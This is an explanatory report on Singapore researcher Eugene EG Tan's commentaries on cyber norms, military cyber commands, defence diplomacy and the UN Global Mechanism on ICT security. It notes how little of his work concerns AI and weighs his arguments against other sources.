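# Eugene EG Tan on artificial intelligence, cyber security and national security in Singapore

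## Who is Eugene EG Tan, and what has he written about AI?

Eugene EG Tan is a researcher in Singapore who studies what states do to one another's computer networks and which rules they will accept for this conduct. He works at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), and has published there since 2015. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of his work. He mentions it in passing in two short commentaries, from July 2025 and July 2026, and it does not appear in any title in his publication record.

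RSIS catalogues most of his work under the name Tan E Guang Eugene, with the family name first. Two other commentators in Singapore have nearly the same name. Eugene K B Tan is a law professor at Singapore Management University. Eugene R.L. Tan is a Senior Research Officer at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. His subjects include Japan's growing military power, according to Fulcrum's *Eugene R.L. Tan* page.

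### His post and his part in training officials

Tan's RSIS staff profile, *Mr Tan E Guang Eugene*, lists his areas of expertise as state behaviour in international issues, cybersecurity, aviation and Singapore's foreign policy. A shorter biography, *Eugene EG Tan*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, adds cyber strategy, cyber diplomacy and cyber deterrence. His interest in aviation dates back to his theses at the University of Otago in New Zealand, where he took a master's degree in international studies and a postgraduate diploma in politics. He took his first degree at the National University of Singapore, where he also taught international relations and comparative politics. His training is in politics rather than computing, and he approaches technology as a problem for governments and diplomats.

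RSIS is a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University. CENS, one of its research units, dates from 1 April 2006. According to CENS's *About us*, its Singaporean and foreign analysts work on a range of national security issues. Its head is Benjamin Ang, a former lawyer and network administrator who has written several pieces with Tan. Under Ang, the centre covers a much wider range of subjects than Tan does. GovWare's conference biography, *Benjamin Ang*, lists subjects from disinformation and extremism to AI, quantum technology, space and biotechnology.

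Most of Tan's writing for a general audience has appeared in RSIS Commentary, a series of short numbered articles on current affairs. The series reached No. 240 for 2025 on 10 December with *Multilateralism Going Forward* (Abdul Rahman and Heiduk, 2025). Each issue carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not represent the school's official position. Tan's commentaries are therefore evidence of what Tan thinks, not statements of RSIS policy, still less of the Singapore government's. The recent ones are about a thousand words long, which leaves little room for evidence or for answering objections.

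He has also taught the rules that he writes about. In February 2020 he was a subject expert on a course in Manila, where the Australian Strategic Policy Institute trained Philippine officials in responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. In March 2022 he was a trainer at a workshop on a checklist for putting cyber norms into practice in ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. That July he did similar work in New York for the United Nations-Singapore Cyber Programme. He had attended a UN consultation on the subject in New York in December 2019. This experience gives him first-hand knowledge of the diplomacy and something of a stake in it, which is relevant when he defends the UN process against its critics.

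### The UN rules behind his work

The United Nations uses the term "information and communications technology", or ICT, where most people would say "cyber". ICT and international security have been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1998. From 2003, as ICT4Peace (2021) recounts, the UN set up a series of six Groups of Governmental Experts to study the subject. Each had a limited membership and term, and those that reported in 2010, 2013 and 2015 reached consensus.

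The 2015 report matters most for Tan's work. It contains eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, which set out what states should and should not do with ICT. Several concern critical infrastructure, the systems on which essential services depend. One covers supply chain security, and another is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with ICT.

Samuel (2025) describes these norms as "voluntary, non-binding". A state takes on a norm by declaring that it will follow it, and decides for itself how to carry it out. It signs no treaty and faces no court or penalty just for breaking the norm. International law also applies, so a cyber operation that ignores a norm may still be unlawful for other reasons, such as violating another state's sovereignty. Voluntary norms can still be useful. In RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*,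 a joint article of August 2025 to which Tan contributed, Louise Marie Hurel points out that France cited violations of the norms when it first publicly blamed another state for a cyber operation, and that Czechia has done the same. The norms gave both governments an agreed standard to cite, though it is harder to tell whether such public blame changes anyone's conduct.

After complaints that the expert groups excluded most countries, the UN created the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), in which every member state may take part. The first OEWG on ICT security met from 2019 to 2021, overlapping with the last of the expert groups, and the second met from 2021 to 2025. Both worked by consensus, so a few states could hold up the rest. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, states spent the second group's early sessions mostly reaffirming what earlier groups had agreed,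 and only later turned to specific proposals, such as a worldwide directory of contact points for use between governments. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the OEWG.

ASEAN's members pledged early, in 2018, to be guided by the eleven norms of 2015, and in February 2025 they published a checklist for implementing them. In *Strengthening Multilateralism in Cyber and Information Domains*, Tan (2025) starts from the pledge and asks what it requires of the region's armed forces.

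None of the eleven norms is specifically about AI. During the second OEWG, some states proposed adding norms on AI and election interference, and Allison Pytlak writes in the RUSI article that these proposals exposed divisions between governments. A scholar of the 2015 norms could therefore build a career in this field without writing about AI.

### Publications since 2015

Of the six commentaries that RSIS lists for Tan in 2015 and 2016, four concern aviation, and the other two deal with China's cyber security policy and the Iran nuclear deal. In his first for RSIS, on 2 April 2015, Tan asked whether airlines should adopt a "three-person rule" after the Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot alone in the cockpit flew an airliner into a mountain. In another aviation commentary, from September 2015, he called for an industry-wide approach to cybersecurity in civil aviation.

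From 2017 Tan wrote mainly about cyberspace. That year he covered how states fight back in cyberspace, the role of the state in dealing with fake news, and the difficulty of getting responsible behaviour online. He published a longer working paper, *Cyber Deterrence in Singapore*, in April 2018. It appears on the CENS publication list *Cyber and Digital* with the subtitle "Framework & Recommendations". Deterrence here means persuading an attacker that an attack will fail or do the attacker more harm than good, which is difficult for a small state facing much larger ones. He wrote about the position of small states again in a 2020 article for the journal *PRISM*, which drew lessons on cyber conflict from Singapore. He also wrote about regional cooperation in these years, in 2019 and 2020 book chapters on cyber norms in ASEAN and a 2018 commentary on "Track II" diplomacy, which scholars and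 retired officials conduct unofficially.

Many of his pieces responded to particular incidents. In May 2020 he wrote about cyber attacks on health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, in July 2020 about Australia's response to a wave of attacks, and in March 2021 about SolarWinds, the operation in which intruders reached American government agencies through a supplier's software update. *Bytes from Ukraine*, published in September 2022, discussed cyber warfare after Russia's invasion. Also in 2022, he and Ang published a study in the *Baltic Yearbook of International Law* on ASEAN's ambiguity about international law and cyber norms. At thirty pages, it is one of his most substantial works. In 2023 he wrote two opinion pieces, on hacking groups based in China and on cyber resilience in Singapore.

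Two commentaries from early 2024 are broader. In February, Tan (2024) identified three internet governance issues on which ASEAN had already begun work and on which he thought it could lead the world. He wanted ASEAN to involve more people from outside government. In March, Tan (2024) argued in *The UN framework of responsible state behaviour for a secure cyber environment* that the security of cyberspace depends on how closely states follow the UN framework, the body of norms, law and cooperative measures that had developed around the 2015 report.

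RSIS's *Research Programmes at CENS* credits him with five publications for 2025. In January he published a chapter on Singapore for a handbook of cyber diplomacy and an article with Ang, which calls the country "painfully aware of its diminutive size" and uses that awareness to explain its diplomacy. In June he was one of six experts in DigWatch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*, where he judged that the second OEWG had made progress despite a "geopolitical storm". The other two were the July commentary on militaries and multilateral cooperation and the August article for RUSI, in which he covered confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of states misreading one another.

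Tan published two pieces in the RSIS Commentary series between January and 10 July 2026. *Unpacking the Upcoming Global Mechanism on ICTs* (Tan and Ang, 2026), published in March, discusses the new UN forum and the place of companies, academics and civil society in it. *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats* (Tan, 2026), published on 2 July, defends meetings between militaries at a time when the American Secretary of War had disparaged them. Its author note still lists him as an Associate Research Fellow.

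The available publication lists have two gaps, from April to December 2024 and after 10 July 2026. His RSIS profile ends with the commentary of March 2024, the CENS list covers only 2025, and the school's list for 2026 stops on 10 July. General searches found nothing by him from either period, but this is weak evidence that he published nothing.

### *Wiring the Domains*

Tan also edited *Wiring The Domains* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) with Ang, Helena Yixin Huang and E-Reng Tan, a research analyst at CENS. The book collects work by RSIS scholars on cyber policy, digital risks and emerging technologies. World Scientific published the 292-page volume on 29 January 2026. It has three parts and a concluding chapter, and it accompanies a podcast of the same name. RSIS lists the four as editors, but booksellers list them as authors, which could mislead a reader into crediting Eugene Tan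 with the contents.

It is uncertain whether Tan wrote any of the book. RSIS's *External Publications for the Year* lists three of its chapters, none by him, on biosecurity education, digital security at sea, and hydrogen made with nuclear power for use in aviation. But those chapters are only six to eight pages each, so a book of this size probably has dozens, and he may well have written one or helped write the conclusion.

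Ang and colleagues' book is just as loosely connected with AI. One bookseller lists it under about sixty keywords, including "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but also "nuclear power", "submarine cables" and "media literacy". Tan was one of its editors, so its arguments about AI are not necessarily his.

### How much of this concerns AI

Tan has written very little about AI. He uses the words "artificial intelligence" once in his July 2025 commentary, as an example of a new technology that adds to uncertainty among states, and four times in his July 2026 commentary, which also covers cybercrime, undersea infrastructure and disinformation. He does not explain in either commentary how an AI system works or what one did in a particular incident.

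His contributions to the two joint articles from 2025 do not mention AI, although other contributors do. In the RUSI article, this may be because Tan covered confidence-building, while Hurel covered threats and Pytlak covered norms, where AI had come up in the negotiations. In the DigWatch article, all six experts addressed the same questions about the OEWG's record and future. Martin Xie of Huawei brought up AI-driven incidents, while Tan wrote about implementation and keeping non-governmental experts involved.

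CENS also divides these subjects among its researchers. RSIS lists four of the centre's 2025 publications under "Emerging Technologies and Security". All four are about AI, and Tan's colleague Asha Hemrajani wrote or co-wrote each of them, while Tan's five are all listed under cybersecurity and cyber diplomacy. The wider school publishes on AI too. Of the 148 commentaries RSIS published in 2026 by 9 July, nine have AI in the title, including one on AI governance by Jose Miguelito Enriquez that came out the day before Tan's on defence diplomacy.

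His known publications include no study of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request, or of Singapore's rules for AI. Some of his older papers may discuss AI without mentioning it in their titles. He was aware of the wider field by September 2021, when he presented at a workshop of ASEAN defence institutes on emerging technologies and their effects on defence.

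## What does he say about AI, militaries and digital threats?

Tan mentions AI in two commentaries on the wider question of how armed forces should behave, and talk to one another, now that they compete partly on computer networks. In July 2025 he argued that militaries with new cyber units need agreed limits. A year later he defended the conferences where officers and officials might work out those limits.

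None of his known talks or press interviews is mainly about AI either. His RSIS profile lists twenty talks and meetings, none with AI in its title, but the list stops in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would be unlikely to show an interest in today's generative AI. He may have discussed AI on the *Wiring the Domains* podcast.

### Questions for the new cyber commands

*Strengthening Multilateralism in Cyber and Information Domains*, published on 21 July 2025, starts from the weakness of small states. Tan says the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the rivalry between the United States and China have made it harder for governments to reach consensus, and that a world in which might makes right is dangerous for countries that cannot answer a larger power's threats. But cyber attacks affect large and small states alike. Good defences are expensive, stopping every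 attack would cost an "astronomical" amount, and even the best-equipped states suffer intrusions. He concludes that states should share information with one another and work with companies, academics and civil society.

It is hard to dispute that no state can stop every attack. Every state could therefore use some help, but it does not follow that others will provide it, or that the help will be worth the secrets a state must give away to get it. Tan seems aware of this difficulty, since he asks for platforms on which states can share information in a way that suits all of them, but he does not describe one.

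Several armed forces in Southeast Asia are building cyber commands, which defend a country's networks and may attack those of others. Tan worries that nobody has to account for who uses these capabilities, or when, where and how, and that this could destabilise a domain that is already opaque. He does not explain how, but a government cannot count a neighbour's stored computer code as it can count warships, and when it finds an intruder in its own networks, it may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Tan does not name a particular command or an incident in which this happened.

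Tan asks militaries under what conditions they should use their cyber and information capabilities, which capabilities they should develop first, and how they can improve their joint operations. He also asks how a state should balance its sovereignty against cooperation with its various foreign security partners. He doesn't answer these questions, which are an agenda for the Digital Defence Symposium, an annual conference on digital threats to armed forces that opened in Singapore the next day.

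Tan writes two sentences about AI. He says that AI and autonomous systems add to uncertainty, and that militaries need to discuss "the human element in decision-making" and the role of leadership in cyber and information operations. He does not explain what he means, but a hypothetical case may help. Suppose a military lets software trace an attack and disable the server it came from. The software could act within seconds, but attackers often work through machines in other countries, so it might disable a bystander's server before any officer had looked at the evidence. Requiring an officer's approval would reduce that danger but give the real attacker more time. Tan does not say how he would weigh these risks, or whether a person should always make certain decisions.

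He is more definite about conduct in general. He wants armed forces to say how they will follow the eleven UN norms, especially in peacetime competition short of armed conflict. He also points to eight voluntary confidence-building measures that the UN working group had listed by 2024. These include sharing national strategies, laws and policies, and exchanging good practice on protecting critical infrastructure.

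Tan finds much less agreement to build on when it comes to information operations. Militaries are taking a larger part in defending against disinformation, and he insists that they do so openly and accountably. This is arguably the commentary's most demanding point, because an army that secretly tries to shape what people believe could damage the public trust it is supposed to protect. The point also applies to AI-generated propaganda, although Tan does not make the connection.

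Near the end he mildly criticises ASEAN. He regards it as a confidence-building measure in itself but says it lacks "actionable outcomes", for example on how international law applies and how to respond to state-sponsored attacks. He also lists five regional cyber centres and networks. Southeast Asia therefore had plenty of places to talk in 2025, which is relevant to his argument a year later for more dialogue.

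### Threats that states cannot agree on

In his July 2026 commentary, *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats*, Tan begins by arguing that governments can tell military threats from civilian ones on land, at sea and in the air. Digital threats affect both sectors, so it is harder to decide which part of a government should deal with them. He adds that many of the technologies involved are cheap and have both civilian and military uses, so a heavily armed state may still be insecure.

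He then argues that states do not agree on what counts as a digital threat, and lists AI among several disputed items. As evidence he refers to the sections on emerging threats in UN documents, but he does not say which governments disagree about AI or why. The reasons matter because they affect whether a meeting of military specialists could help. Some governments might doubt that AI is much of a threat, while others might accept the danger but want a different UN body to handle it. The specialists could address the doubts by comparing what each country has seen, but they have no power to decide which UN body handles the subject.

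This leads to Tan's main claim, that defence diplomacy can establish "commonly acceptable practices" even when states have not reached agreement. The idea is plausible, because if several militaries routinely warn their neighbours before a large cyber exercise, others may come to expect a warning even without a signed agreement. Tan thinks the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual gathering of defence ministers in Singapore, covers too many topics for such work. He prefers the Digital Defence Symposium, where participants can concentrate on one domain.

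He twice describes the partners in this work as "like-minded", but does not address the tension this creates in his argument. Like-minded states are the most likely to agree on common practices, but they are also the least likely to mistake one another's intentions and go to war. If the purpose is to reduce the risk of conflict, the meetings need to include rivals, who will find it much harder to agree on common practices.

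### The "Regulation Paradox"

Tan takes the idea of a "Regulation Paradox" in new technology from Chan Chun Sing, Singapore's Minister for Defence, and credits him with it. Chan described the paradox in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026), delivered at the Shangri-La Dialogue on 31 May. A government that regulates too early may stifle innovation, but if it waits too long, norms will have become entrenched and hard to reverse. An early ban on military AI, for example, might rule out useful defensive tools that nobody has built yet, while a late one would mean asking armies to give up systems they had already bought and trained with.

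This is more a dilemma about timing than a paradox, and a government can't tell from it which mistake is worse. Tan adds that the right moment is hard to find. He then says that more rules are needed, which implies that the moment has come for AI, but he gives no reason and proposes no particular rule. He also words this loosely, calling for rules "to protect the use of technologies such as artificial intelligence and ransomware". Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment, so he presumably means protection against misuse. For AI, the wording is ambiguous, because a rule that protects its use could conflict with one that restricts it.

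Chan's fuller answer to his own problem was for smaller coalitions of willing states to work alongside multilateral institutions. He called these institutions the pillars of international cooperation, but he did not want to be "held hostage by the lowest common denominator". His example was GUIDE, a set of non-binding principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, which 17 countries had launched the day before. On AI, he said that Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene global discussions on its military use. Voluntary principles like GUIDE partly resolve the dilemma, because a small group can adopt them early and revise them later more easily than a treaty. But the states that cause most concern can stay outside.

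### Hegseth's case against conferences

Tan wrote his 2026 commentary in response to a speech by Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War. He contrasts the speech's best-known line, "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs", with a call by ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, for practical cooperation and a rules-based regional order.

In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), Hegseth said that America's allies had let their own forces decline while they relied on American power. He judged alliances by their military formations and thought that rules were worthless unless states could back them with force. "We don't need more conferences," he said. "We need more combat power." He wanted allies and partners to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence, the level South Korea had committed to. That would be a large increase for Southeast Asia, where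 spending is around 2 to 3 per cent, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5*.

Tan's best reply is that ships and submarines do not protect a country against cheap digital attacks. This is surely right, but it only partly answers Hegseth, who was talking about deterring China in the western Pacific, where ships and submarines plainly matter, and did not mention cyber attacks or AI. A Hegseth supporter could also accept everything Tan says about digital threats and conclude that countries should spend more on their cyber forces. Tan's reply shows that arms are insufficient, but not that conferences help.

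Tan also leaves out a passage that would have helped his argument. Hegseth told the same audience that American officers and officials were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often, and that open lines between the two militaries "reduce the risk of miscalculation". Hegseth therefore agreed with Tan that talking can make conflict less likely. They differ over large multilateral conferences, and over how much diplomacy can achieve without force behind it. The difference still matters for Singapore, because a direct line between Washington and Beijing gives small states no say. Tan could have pressed this point, given how much he emphasised the position of small states in 2025.

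There may be little disagreement about security spending. Tan says that defence diplomacy does not mean spending less on security, and Singapore pursues both. Hegseth praised Singapore for investing heavily in its military, and Chan told the Dialogue that stronger capabilities make Singapore a more credible partner.

### Do the meetings reduce risk?

Tan calls security conferences "invaluable for risk reduction" but gives no evidence, though even a short commentary has room for one example. He describes no crisis that contacts at these conferences defused, cites no research, and quotes no participant who acted differently after attending.

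Tan's colleagues Ang and Faizal (2024) point out in *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* that it is hard to establish who is behind a cyber attack or a disinformation campaign, so a third party can trick one state into blaming another. They think regular contact between cyber defenders can help to prevent this. One of their examples is an audio deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real voice, that circulated in 2024. In it, President Marcos of the Philippines appeared to order his forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. If Chinese commanders had believed it, a call to someone they knew in Manila might have cleared the matter up.

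That is a sensible account of how dialogue could work, and better than Tan's. But Ang and Faizal do not report that anyone made such a call, in this case or any other. Deepfake videos also spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, according to a paper on military AI from RSIS (2025). These examples are good evidence of the danger, but they are little help in judging whether an annual symposium reduces it.

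RSIS's *The 2nd Digital Defence Symposium* (2024) mostly records attendance. It reports more than 200 participants from 22 countries, with speakers from Microsoft, US Indo-Pacific Command and a Chinese research institute. Having Americans and Chinese at the same event partly addresses the worry about like-minded partners, but the Chinese speaker was a scholar, and the list of speakers includes no Chinese officer. Senior ASEAN cyber defence officials held a roundtable on the sidelines. RSIS concludes that the symposium strengthens cooperation, but it mentions no resulting agreement or change in practice.

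Neither RSIS nor Tan is a neutral judge of the symposium's value. The school organises it with the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), which Singapore launched in 2023 under the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting. Tan openly names his employer as an organiser in both commentaries, and he may well be right. But in both years he was recommending his own school's event shortly before it took place, and a sceptic would want evidence from someone else.

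Better evidence may come from the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise. In July 2026, CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) reported that Singapore would host it alongside that year's symposium. Unlike a panel discussion, an exercise lets organisers measure how quickly one military passes a warning to another, and whether it does better the next time.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

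In 2026, Tan mentioned that separate UN groups were dealing with military AI and with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, but he did not discuss the groups' work. Four months later, the talks on autonomous weapons reached a decision that is relevant to his argument.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. Russia objected, and the convention works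 by consensus. An all-night session failed to overcome the Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to start negotiating legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Experts will instead continue to draft rules until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The title of Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the result fairly.

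Tan could take some comfort from this. States that disagreed about a treaty still agreed to keep drafting, and they may end up with a voluntary text much like the UN's cyber norms. But the outcome also gives Hegseth's side a good argument. Most of the parties wanted binding law, but even at a specialised conference they could not get the consent of Russia, a major military power, and it is not clear how further meetings would produce it. Under Chan's approach the willing states could go ahead on their own, but this would leave Russia outside.

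Even a binding treaty on these weapons would leave open much of Tan's 2025 question about human judgement in cyber and information operations, where software might disable a network or spread a false story without firing anything. The treaty also might not cover AI that only advises commanders. Southeast Asian states are interested in these decision-support systems as well as in autonomous weapons, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. *AI and Military Decision-Making: When Warning Outruns Understanding* (Phua, 2026), published in the same RSIS series three days before Tan's commentary, discusses AI in military sensing, warning and decision support. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy a rule that merely requires human approval, but might not be exercising any judgement.

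## Who does he think should shape the rules, and can the United Nations deliver them?

Tan thinks that states should make the rules for cyberspace, but with much more help from the companies, academics and civil society groups that know how it works. He and Benjamin Ang set out this view most fully in their commentary of 27 March 2026 on the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum that first met three days later. They accept that only states will have a vote, but they want the other groups to get a proper hearing and doubt that the forum will give them one.

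### A forum with no closing date

The Global Mechanism took over the old working group's subjects: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity building (helping states acquire the skills and institutions they need to protect themselves). According to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), it runs in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference. States meet for one week a year in plenary and another in two "dedicated thematic groups", one on security challenges and one on capacity building. Every decision needs consensus in the plenary.

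According to Tan and Ang, governments chose a permanent forum because they recognised that they would not settle their differences soon but still thought a lasting agreement worth pursuing. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that the old group's deadlines pushed negotiators to agree on a text, whereas a government that dislikes a draft can now wait for next year. But delegates no longer have to spend time arguing about which body should come next.

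Tan and Ang expect progress on international law and norms to be "painfully incremental, if any". They cite the use of offensive cyber operations in conflicts from Ukraine to Venezuela and Iran. Governments that find these operations useful are unlikely to accept new limits on them, and some already violate existing law on sovereignty and the use of force. RUSI's *UN Norms* similarly argues that no major power is willing to renounce such operations and that UN negotiators routinely leave espionage out of their talks.

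The old group's record also supports the forecast. In Global Partners Digital (2025), international law is "arguably the most divisive issue" of the whole process. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, find broad agreement that international law applies in cyberspace, but continuing disputes over what it requires in practice, for example on sovereignty and the use of force. States also disagreed about whether to carry out the existing voluntary norms or negotiate binding rules, and under consensus neither camp can outvote the other. (Tan and Ang credit the group with four annual progress reports. There were three and a final report, which makes no difference to their argument.)

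### Where they expect more

Tan and Ang call capacity building the "most achievable" part of the old group's work, because states differ widely in their cyber skills and many want help. A government can also accept training without conceding anything about international law.

According to a July 2025 United Nations transcript, *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025 will convene for its eleventh (and last)*, the German researcher Valentin Weber told delegates that half of their countries had not designated critical infrastructure sectors. A government that has not decided which systems are critical can hardly carry out the norms on protecting them. Outside experts could help it draw up a list without a treaty.

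Tan and Ang also have hopes for the eight confidence-building measures. The most developed is the directory of contact points, in which each government names officials others can contact about a cyber incident. More than 115 states had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* mentions a standard template for the states' messages.

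Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's computers in one country, and investigators trace it to a server in another. They can't tell whether the second country's government ordered the attack or criminals rented the server. The first government looks up its counterpart in the directory, describes the attack and asks for help. If the other side finds the server and disconnects it, the hospital is safer and the two governments have less reason to suspect each other. But a government that had ordered the attack could acknowledge the message and do nothing.

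RUSI considers the UN measures "largely symbolic" for reasons like these. During the Cold War, rival armies reassured each other by giving notice of military movements, whereas a cyber attacker relies on surprise. Also, most UN members are not potential opponents in a cyber conflict, so exchanges among them do little to prevent one. This is a strong objection to relying on the directory to restrain the major powers, but a weaker one to using it against criminals or to clear up a misunderstanding between two governments that both want to avoid trouble.

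### How one state can keep an organisation out

The accreditation rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, give each state a veto in practice. An organisation without consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council applies during an annual window, and one state's objection is enough to block the application. The objecting state must inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then consults informally for up to three months. She can still ask the forum to accredit the organisation, but this requires consensus, which the objecting state can withhold. Successful applicants may attend plenaries and review conferences for the rest of the five-year cycle, and speak in sessions set aside for them.

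Tan and Ang say that a small number of states, which they do not name, consider these participants unwelcome because the forum is an inter-state process. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report that 92 organisations applied in the first window and states blocked 50, with Russia alone objecting to 43. Both disclose that they work with organisations on the blocked list, but EU Cyber Direct gives the same totals.

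Defenders of the objections point out that all states agreed to the procedure, and argue that it helps keep politics out of the discussions. RUSI's less formal explanation is that states with advanced cyber forces do not want to discuss them in front of outsiders. China and Russia are particularly resistant, but the reluctance was once widespread. At a dinner in 2013, an American technology company invited the government negotiators to speak, and none did.

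Accreditation did little for Tan and Ang's own centre. They were glad that the UN recorded their contribution to the old working group, but disappointed that many states were absent during the short time allowed for it. The transcript from July 2025 shows that the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, gave each organisation three minutes before the microphone went off. Gafoor moved on to the next organisation while the RSIS speaker was still offering to host or organise meetings.

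### A process outside the room

RSIS proposed a parallel process that morning. Experts would form study groups matching the forum's thematic groups and meet during the year, in person and online, whether or not their organisations had accreditation. Interested officials could join some of the discussions. Each study group would then send a memorandum to the corresponding group of states, which could invite experts to give a briefing on it.

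This would avoid the veto, which applies only to the forum's formal meetings. Gafoor told the same session that nothing in the rules prevented anyone from convening such events. The experts also don't need accreditation to send in their findings, because excluded organisations can still make written submissions, as Hakmeh and Kaspar note.

RSIS originally suggested that the chair of the forum, or of its thematic groups, could appoint the body that would organise the experts. An appointment would give the reports some official standing, but states could object to it. At the forum's first meeting, Russia, with Iran's support, insisted that consensus must govern all aspects of the thematic groups' work, including their dealings with outsiders. The 2026 commentary does not mention an appointment. The process can go ahead without one, but delegates have less reason to pay attention to it.

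Canada and Chile wanted a more direct remedy, in which states would decide on an applicant by majority vote as a last resort if they could not reach consensus. According to interface's *Position Statement*, 41 states supported this. But the states that wanted to keep the veto had to agree to the change, and the final rules do not include it. The main advantage of Tan and Ang's less ambitious proposal is that experts can start meeting without anyone's consent.

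The study groups would still need funding. RSIS suggested that states or other organisations could provide it as a form of capacity building. Tan and Ang say that the plan needs "support from national, regional, and international entities", but they name no funder. Online meetings are cheap, but a year-round process also needs staff to run it and write the reports. The European Union is an obvious candidate to fund this. It has committed €140 million to cyber capacity-building projects, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), and favours a larger role for outside experts. But European money would make it easier for Russia to dismiss the reports as European lobbying. A mixture of funders, including some from Asia, would be safer but probably harder to arrange.

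The objecting states would probably also take little notice of the reports. RSIS's model is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), an unofficial body that advises the region's governmental security forum and has Chinese and Russian members. In a memorandum on international law and cyberspace, CSCAP (2022) records that its Russian member asked to replace "cybersecurity" with "security in the use of ICTs", and "rules-based cyberspace" with "open, secure and stable ICT environment". So the Russian participants read the text closely, but they disputed its basic terms and were not speaking for their government. The reports would probably be more useful to small delegations with few experts of their own.

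Tan and Ang end by arguing that "practical engagement, not procedural access" will decide whether the forum succeeds. Hakmeh and Kaspar disagree. They value the outside channels but don't think these can replace a place in the negotiations, because governments' positions have often hardened by the time outsiders see a text. This would be a serious problem for Tan and Ang if the forum were about to draft new law, but they expect it to draft very little and to do its useful work through training and contacts, so their position is at least consistent.

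### The forecast after two sessions

The organisational session of 30–31 March went badly even by Tan and Ang's standards. States could not adopt an agenda for the July plenary. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, the most contested question was who should appoint the officials to lead the thematic groups.

States had settled some of this by the first substantive session, on 20–24 July. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records that they adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also confirmed Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the thematic groups, although Nicaragua, Venezuela and others thought states should formally choose them. She had consulted the eight states that objected to outside organisations, but none had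 changed its position.

Fourteen accredited organisations asked to speak that week, according to the United Nations transcript of their session. RSIS was not among them, but this does not show that a state blocked it, since it may not have applied or asked to speak. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations did speak, and argued for legally binding agreements, a position Russia shared. Russia's objections therefore did not keep out every non-state organisation.

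Tan and Ang have been right so far, though one plenary is too little to settle a forecast about a permanent body. The clearest decisions were about procedure, and states were still divided over binding law. They agreed more on confidence-building. Russia wanted to improve the contact directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while the EU wanted states to put the existing measures into practice early, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026). The directory has a reasonable chance of success if two such opponents both want governments to be able to reach each other in an emergency.

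The thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026, and outsiders may find them easier to enter. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which more than 30 organisations and experts supported, argues that states' objections do not apply to these informal meetings, but some governments want the same restrictions at all meetings. If the groups admit the excluded experts, the UN will have provided part of what Tan and Ang wanted from a separate process.

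Tan and Ang report "positive feedback" on their own proposal without saying from whom, and it has no evident sponsor. Some of the coordination is already happening informally. In July, several organisations, including Access Now and Kenya's KICTANet, said that their statements reflected consultations among a wider group of stakeholders. EU Cyber Direct has called for a permanent community of experts and officials that would stay in contact between sessions, which is close to Tan and Ang's idea but is not the system of study groups that RSIS described.

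### What states said about AI

In this commentary, Tan and Ang come closest to discussing AI when they list "the security implications of emerging technologies" among the subjects on which non-state experts have more work to do.

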